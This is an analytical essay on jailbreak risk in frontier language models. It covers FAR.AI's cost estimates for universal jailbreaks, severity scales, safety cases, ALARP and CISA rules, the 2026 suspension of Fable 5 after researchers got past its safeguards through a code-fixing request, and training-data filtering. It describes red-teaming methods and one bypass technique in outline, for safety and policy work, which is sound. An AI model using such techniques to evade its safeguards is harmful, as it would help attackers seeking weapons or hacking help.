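The formula is useless once people share a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 people each try once at a 1.4% success rate, about 14 succeed, and the developer has about 986 failed attempts to notice. If they all use a posted jailbreak that works nine times out of ten, about 900 succeed, and the developer has only about 100 failures to notice. The risk then depends mostly on how many people have the jailbreak and how soon the developer blocks it.

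### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, has tried to estimate how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports FAR.AI's July tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The chats were short, so the test does not show whether a jailbreak would keep working through a long task with tools, which Anthropic and AISI also check.

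The attacks combined 67 known techniques, most adapted from public sources. Software made 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

Automated graders classified which answers counted as jailbreaks. The team checked the graders against 600 answers labelled by people, and the graders matched those labels 89% of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were, so the true number of working jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

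| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the tester's 500 | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
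| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced. Someone who needs only one jailbreak can't get it for that average price, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who tests attacks one at a time, drops those that fail a quick trial on eight requests, and confirms the rest on about 100. They multiply the price of a query by the number of queries per attack and the number of attacks the attacker has to try. They also correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick amount to a single weakness.

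The $14,200 comes from a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would. Timm and colleagues converted that limit into a minimum expected cost, though a lucky attacker could pay much less. The figure is the same wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology. It reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so Fable 5's defences could be slightly or vastly better than it suggests.

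*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, is less careful than the technical report. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, but neither the random attacks nor the tester's choices produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also illustrates the gap between models by comparing $58 with $14,000. It is fairer to compare the cost of the first jailbreak in each case, which still gives a gap of about 70 to 140 times.

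When the team asked up to ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

FAR.AI acknowledges several limits. It left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. AISI's automated attack does adapt, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch. OpenAI mitigated those, but a zero in FAR.AI's table clearly does not mean that none exist. In calculating costs, FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its software.

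The prices in the table cover only the queries, not the attacker's time or the risk of being banned or investigated by the police, so they don't reflect the benefit of a developer's good monitoring.

FAR.AI's comparison included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. In the test without jailbreaks, Fable 5's classifiers blocked every harmful request before the model could answer, and its wide safety margin presumably helped. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tries to correct for the omission of harmless requests by rewarding models for answering them as well as for refusing harmful ones.

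Even so, the difference between the four models is too large to be explained by the method alone. It also limits what one developer's safeguards can achieve, because a user can try Grok 4.5 if Fable 5 refuses to help with a nerve agent. Anthropic may have greatly reduced the risk from its own model while the risk to the public has fallen much less.

### Grading a jailbreak

The price of finding a jailbreak does not show how much damage the jailbreak could do. Vendors rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's mid-2026 draft scale as an attempt to do the same for jailbreaks.

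Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Its detailed rules separate knowledge of hacking from skill with language models. Capability gain concerns hacking, so its score falls if the attacker has to pick out the few good answers from many bad ones. Ease of weaponisation concerns the effort and the language model skill that an attacker needs to use a known jailbreak. A jailbreak scores zero on breadth if it helps with only one vulnerability. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on discoverability, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

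The residual risk can change even if the model doesn't. It drops when other tools catch up, as they did with Log4Shell, and it can rise overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak that had been secret. A developer would therefore have to repeat the scoring, much as an engineer retests a valve.

CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality corresponds to Anthropic's breadth. The unlocks axis covers how dangerous the released content is and corresponds to Anthropic's capability gain. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's list, measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. AISI's attack on Fable 5 shows why measuring depth is useful, because the attack worked on single questions within hours but was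 still unreliable on long tasks days later.

CNAS and Anthropic also disagree about who should score jailbreaks. CNAS wants American government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Developers currently score jailbreaks themselves and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, also decide alone how quickly to respond. A common scale would not by itself change either practice.

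The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades them by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be moving towards agreement on what to rate.

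None of these scales measures the residual risk, because they rate only known jailbreaks. The risk also depends on how many people will use those jailbreaks and how many others remain undiscovered. In software security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System partly addresses this by using records of past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Jailbreaks have no comparable public record on which to base such predictions.

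### From a jailbreak to harm

A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon leads to an attack only if the instructions are correct and the user can follow them, get the materials and act without being stopped. Suppose two attempts a year succeed, as in the example of the shared weakness. If half of the instructions are correct, one user in ten can follow them, and one in twenty of those users carries out an attack, the expected number of attacks is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. These numbers are also invented, and there is much less evidence about the real ones than about jailbreaks.

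FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, but not whether it was correct. Anthropic's tests had shown that some jailbreaks make a model much worse at answering hard questions. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models get more capable, so developers should not count on it as another layer of defense.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual method as a controlled study that compares what people can do with and without an AI system. If 30 of 100 people complete a task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it with only a search engine, the model's uplift is ten percentage points. To estimate what safeguards prevent, researchers would need a third group that has to get past the safeguards first. The safeguards' contribution would be the difference between that group's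 success rate and the success rate of people with an unprotected model.

Nobody can run such a trial on a real weapon. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes, and their volunteers differ from terrorists in motivation and patience. A careful trial can also take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model.

Tests of unprotected models are quicker and show roughly what capabilities a perfect jailbreak would expose. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards and judged that, overall, it remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up from earlier models. But a high score on a biology benchmark does not show that an attacker could use the model to build a working weapon.

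Counting incidents would avoid these problems if the counts were reliable. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers used models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group used them in its operations, and state hackers used them in cyberattacks. These cases show that dangerous people use models, but they seldom show whether a jailbreak was necessary or whether the attack would have happened anyway. Anthropic's counts of banned accounts do not supply the missing information, because the harm may happen where the company cannot see it.

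Even a perfect count of rare disasters would be weak evidence of their true rate. If three years passed without a mass-casualty attack that depended on a jailbreak, then by the rule FAR.AI used for its upper costs, the true rate could still be as high as one a year. Better models would also have come out during those years, so the early part of the record would have little bearing on the current risk.

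In other dangerous industries, operators combine evidence like this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For a model's safeguards, the developer would state who the attackers are, how much effort they would need, how each layer performed in tests, and what would invalidate the argument, such as a newly published jailbreak or a large gain in the model's abilities. The central claim could be Anthropic's aim for Fable 5, that universal jailbreaks should take long enough to develop for the company to detect them first. The case would then need to state how many hours an attacker would take to develop a jailbreak and how many the company would take to detect it.

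Researchers have begun to work out what the evidence should look like. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes how to test safeguards against misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Forum's members assess theirs and where the methods fall short. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It notes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out some others, including access controls and monitoring after release.

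GovAI wants developers to report results separately for each way they offer a model, because a trusted-user programme may have weaker filters than the public version. It also suggests combining the results into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a system can resist, much like the security levels in IEC 62443. These levels would let a regulator require more protection for a more dangerous model without knowing the annual number of attacks.

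Developers' own safety policies do not yet do this reliably. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits five companies with fuller safety frameworks but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a threshold, an engineer doing a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would have a failure rate but no way to tell whether it was low enough.

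### The numbers nobody has

Even a developer that wanted to publish a full calculation would be missing these figures:

- how many serious attempts people make each year, including those that look innocent;
- how often an attacker who adapts to the defences can beat every layer with the same text;
- how many working jailbreaks people are keeping secret, and who has them;
- what share of successful misuse the developer never notices;
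- how often a dangerous answer leads to real harm that would not have happened without it.

A developer could estimate some parts of the residual risk better than outsiders can. It can test its layers of defense together, and it can plant simulated attacks in its own traffic to see how many its monitoring catches. The number of secret jailbreaks and the chance that an answer leads to harm are harder to estimate, because they depend on people the developer may never hear about.

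Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their uncertainty. Suppose there are 10 to 1,000 serious attempts a year, a shared weakness defeats every layer in 0.1% to 10% of them, and 0.01% to 1% of those successes lead to serious harm. The expected rate of serious harm is then between once in a million years and once a year. A developer can use a range that wide to defend almost any decision. The calculation is more useful for choosing between controls, because halving how often all the layers fail together would roughly halve the risk at either end of the range.

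## Accepting the risk, withdrawing the model or removing the hazard

An organisation has to accept the residual risk, withdraw the flawed component, or redesign it so that an attacker has less to exploit, even if its estimate of that risk is poor. Industrial safety law and government computing have rules for making this choice, but there is no agreed rule for language models. In June 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought over a model that had been on sale for three days.

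### Who accepts the risk, and by what standard

In an American federal agency, a senior official has to accept the risk in writing. NIST's risk management framework calls this person the authorising official, who reads an assessment of a system's controls and remaining weaknesses, then signs or refuses to sign an authorisation to operate. Staff can prepare the decision, but only the official can make it. This makes one person answerable but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

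Under British safety law, the test for accepting a risk is whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, in which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a practicable safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the owner must show that they are.

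Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £2 million of harm, and it will run for another 20 years. The expected harm is £40,000. A £60,000 guard that prevents the accident would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, because £60,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £40,000. A £4 million redesign would surely be grossly out of proportion, at 100 times the benefit. The judgment sets no ratio, so people can argue about the cases in between.

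HSE also considers some risks intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests limiting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers at work and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk.

The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") suits a component that nobody can patch, because it does not require zero risk. The owner has to consider what else they could reasonably do, and the answer can change whenever someone invents a better control.

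### When the equipment has to go

The American government has largely taken the decision away from owners of "edge devices", such as the firewalls and routers that connect an organisation's network to the outside. CISA issued a directive on these devices in February 2026. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches for it. State-backed hackers use unsupported devices to get into the rest of a network.

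Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists what civilian agencies have to do:

- immediately install any update that a device can take without disrupting critical work;
- within three months, find all their devices on CISA's list of unsupported models;
- within a year, replace those that have already passed their end-of-support date;
- within 18 months, remove all the unsupported devices they have identified;
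- within two years, set up a continuous process for spotting devices that are about to lose support.

The directive treats compensating controls as a stopgap at most. The fact sheet advises owners who cannot replace a device immediately to run its latest supported software, and warns that the risks of ageing devices become harder and more expensive to manage. But CISA leaves some room for negotiation. CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices* reports that an official, Nick Andersen, promised to work with agencies on cases such as hard-to-replace operational technology.

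CyberScoop reports that CISA has no power to make agencies comply with the directive. Help Net Security writes that the directive has legal force, but that CISA does not fine anyone for ignoring it. Agencies usually try to follow such directives.

CISA can be this strict because replacements are on the market. The directive's background text, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, calls the risk from these devices "disproportionate and unacceptable" and says agencies can remove it through ordinary planning and purchasing. CISA had already made the same distinction in an emergency directive about two flaws in Cisco firewalls, which required agencies to disconnect firewall models that had lost support but let them keep the others if they upgraded them.

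Withdrawal is harder when someone's health depends on the device. In June 2019, Medtronic warned people who used its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps, which communicate by radio. A notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, explains that a stranger nearby could connect to a pump and make it deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update these models. The Hospitalist reports that the company identified 4,000 affected patients in the United States, and quotes the FDA as saying that it knew of no one who had been harmed but considered the risk significant if left unaddressed.

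The FDA told patients what to watch for and worked with Medtronic to help them switch to newer pumps. It labeled the action a Class II recall, the middle of three levels, which covers products that may cause temporary harm or have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Medtronic notified customers again in *URGENT* (2023), three and a half years after the first warning, so some of the pumps were presumably still in use.

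A patient can reasonably choose to keep a pump that cannot be patched for a while, because they get the benefit and bear most of the risk. A federal agency that keeps an old firewall puts other people's data at risk. A chatbot that can help someone break into a power company is more like the firewall, because the people who would lose their electricity have not agreed to the risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5

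In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with heavy safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the American government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

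Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them. But a source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat.

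The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national, so it cut everyone off, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

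InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier and reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

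### The case for pulling it and the case against

Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and officials could reasonably believe it. The safety of the public version depended entirely on those safeguards, and people had bypassed them within three days. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Nobody could know that week how much further the technique would go. Withdrawing a model is easier to reverse than data theft or sabotage, because the model can come back online as soon as it is ready.

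A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, which suggests that what officials had asked for was feasible. An administration official said the government had left other companies' models alone because none had reached the level of Mythos.

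Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. When the company reran the tests on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took an ordinary tool away from defenders without depriving attackers of anything.

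Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models altogether. It thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, as it wrote when it launched the model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process for doing so, with clear technical grounds.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and found the government's response "way out of line" with it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that defenders need models that answer them.

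Anthropic's tests are convincing about what Amazon's report demonstrated, but they don't show what the same technique might have achieved against a harder target, which officials had more reason to fear. AISI's partial success against Fable 5, described earlier, suggests that this fear was reasonable. But the export order was poorly matched to the danger, because as written it would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while locking out a security team in an allied country.

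### What a ban can buy

Schneier doubted that the order would help at all. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that there is "no foolproof way" to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks, and that the danger comes from models in general becoming more capable. A company in Prague reproduced the few Mythos results that outsiders could check, using a smaller, cheaper model and a better "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Schneier assumes that rival companies' best models are at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year behind, in which case a ban can only delay the problem.

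A delay of a few months can still help. Each extra month would have let the members of Project Glasswing fix more flaws before the public, including criminals, got a similar model. Schneier accepts that a delay might be useful if societies used it to agree on what to do, but sees no institution that could bring them together. The essay recommends public funding for open models and harnesses that give up some power for safety. This would give people a safer choice, but wouldn't stop anyone from picking a more dangerous one.

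CNAS concluded from the same episode that the US government will face more jailbreaks and should have a permanent process for handling them. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The agencies would also collect reports of new jailbreaks, grade the jailbreaks on the four axes described earlier, and decide when they could be made public.

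The response would then depend on how serious the jailbreak is. For a minor one, the developer might only have to block the technique. More serious ones could require the developer to overhaul the safeguards, check users' identities or, in the most serious cases, end public access. CNAS also suggests protecting the likely targets. If a jailbreak makes hacking easier for many people, the government can help the organisations they are likely to attack.

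Under this scheme, officials in June would have had options between accepting Anthropic's word and shutting the model down. But CNAS does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response, and that was the main thing the two sides disagreed about.

### Which rule fits a jailbreak

Fable 5 was a supported product by CISA's definition, because Anthropic was monitoring it for defects and could update its safeguards, so the end-of-support rule does not fit it. The rule fits a downloaded open-weight model much better, because the copy is unsupported from the first day unless its operator maintains it. CISA's directive covers only network equipment, but an organisation could likewise refuse to run a model that nobody maintains.

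CISA has another rule for products that still have support. CISA (2026) announced this directive on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out. It tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the four questions that determine how urgent a flaw is. The questions also apply reasonably well to the June jailbreak.

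| Question | The jailbreak of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Can the public reach the component? | Yes |
| Are attackers known to be exploiting the flaw? | No public evidence of it |
| Can an attacker automate the exploit? | Probably, since software can send requests |
| Does it give partial or total control? | Partial, judging by what Amazon obtained |

If a flaw meets all four conditions, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already exploited it. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, which *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls "bordering on unrealistic". The June jailbreak met only two of the conditions, or three if partial control counts as serious enough, so an engineer following this rule would probably have kept the model running while preparing a fix. But the alert notes that CISA's guidance does not cover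 flaws that have no patch. The guidance can help a developer decide how urgently to block one jailbreak, but not whether to keep selling a model that will always have others.

ALARP does cover that case. It would not require Anthropic to withdraw the model just because a jailbreak existed, but Anthropic would have to show that it had taken every measure whose burden was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. The new classifier was practicable, since Anthropic built it, and its main drawback was that it interrupted more programmers. If the jailbreak posed a real danger, ALARP would have required the classifier. If any weaker model could do the same things, the classifier removed almost no risk, and even a modest burden might have been too much.

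So the dispute about what the jailbreak added matters a great deal, and under ALARP the developer has to prove its side. Officials were right to want evidence before they accepted Anthropic's assurances. If the company's account of the phone call is accurate, giving it 90 minutes to respond is much harder to justify.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also has a limit. It works for a single jailbreak whose results people can get elsewhere. But if every developer could excuse a weakness because a competitor had the same one, no developer would have to fix the weaknesses they share.

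Based on the public evidence, engineers would probably have left Fable 5 in service, demanded a fix by a fixed date and watched the traffic closely until then. They would also have wanted to know who was accepting the risk. Before 12 June, Anthropic accepted it on behalf of people who had no say. The government then took over the decision without a published standard.

### What you don't have can't leak

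Chemical engineers prefer to avoid this kind of argument by removing the hazard. In 1974 a cloud of leaking cyclohexane exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Many in the industry responded by adding alarms, valves and procedures. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked why the plant had needed so much flammable liquid. His 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak", argued for removing the hazard instead.

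The approach became known as inherently safer design. An engineer can keep a smaller amount of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. Each of these measures still works when the alarms fail. They are best made before the plant is built, and HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* particularly emphasizes reducing risk at the design stage.

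A language model's dangerous abilities are a hazard like the cyclohexane. Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring are all meant to contain abilities the model has. No jailbreak could bring out an ability the model never acquired. This case is an exception to Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

The obvious way to try to remove the hazard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out documents about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set. To filter the data, they first searched for suspicious terms, which takes little computation, and then used a classifier to examine the matching documents more closely. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

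The filtered models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

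This result matters most for open-weight models. Filtering is the only safeguard described here that carries over to every copy of the model. Someone who downloads a model can remove its other safeguards, but to add the knowledge it lacks, they have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes some of the expertise they wanted from the model.

Later experiments suggest that filtering works on other subjects and may work better on larger models. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's accuracy above chance on harmful questions by a third, without a noticeable loss on other tasks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tested removing individual tokens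 as well as whole documents. Removing tokens did less damage than removing documents to the abilities they wanted to keep. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed like models trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But all these models were small by commercial standards, and a much stronger model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

### Where filtering stops working

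O'Brien and colleagues found a serious gap in their filtered models, which could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it. In Kletz's terms, this is like a plant that no longer stores the chemical but can still pipe it in from a neighbour. Filtering therefore protects a chatbot with no outside access better than an agent that can search the web. It also works better for information that is hard to find than for facts in standard textbooks.

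Filtering training data is less suited to preventing hacking than to preventing the development of biological weapons. A developer could remove the documents that explain how to grow a particular virus and still have a useful assistant, but the knowledge needed to break into software is mostly the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Amazon's researchers, for example, got their results by asking Fable 5 to fix code. A model that could not notice a missing check on a web form could not exploit it, and would also be a poor programmer. Filtering could remove ready-made attack tools and manuals, but a model that reasons well about code could probably reconstruct many of them.

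Biology falls in between, as the venom research described earlier showed. A filter also applies to every user. A developer can relax a classifier for a biologist whose identity it has checked, but a filtered model lacks the removed knowledge, so the biologist would need a separately trained model. That expense may be worthwhile for a few highly dangerous subjects, but it would be hard to justify for programming, which is one of the main things people pay for.

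Deployers can apply Kletz's principle more simply by leaving out the dangerous function, even if they can't change the model. An assistant that never needs to make payments should not have a payment tool. A program that only counts invoices may not need a language model.

### Holding back the next model

In November 2026 Anthropic withheld models before anyone outside had reported a jailbreak in them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its existing classifiers were below the standard Anthropic thought more capable models needed. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it did further testing and strengthened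 its monitoring.

Some news reports confused the release pause with a different delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay does not affect the models already on sale. The release pause has no fixed length and will end when Anthropic decides that its classifiers are good enough.

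The pause is compatible with Anthropic's position in June, when it objected to withdrawing a model over a jailbreak. In June it could point to weaker models that did the same things, but it can't do that for a model more capable than anything the public can buy. Delaying a launch is also less disruptive than a recall, since no customers depend on the product yet. Risks are easiest to reduce at the design stage, and next easiest in the weeks before release.

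Amodei presents Anthropic's delays as costly, and they may well be, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard, tests against it and decides when it has passed. It has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's, which should make it harder for Anthropic to fool itself, but the evaluators do not approve the release. Amodei wants legislation that could impose such pauses on the whole industry and, Johnson reports, would let a federal centre decide when to call one.

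Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero". An organisation that uses language models therefore has to decide for itself whether to accept the remaining risk, whatever the developer decides about release. For some uses, it should heed the warning from the NCSC's David C that a language model may be the wrong tool. A waterworks, for example, might let a model summarise its maintenance records but not connect it to the pumps.
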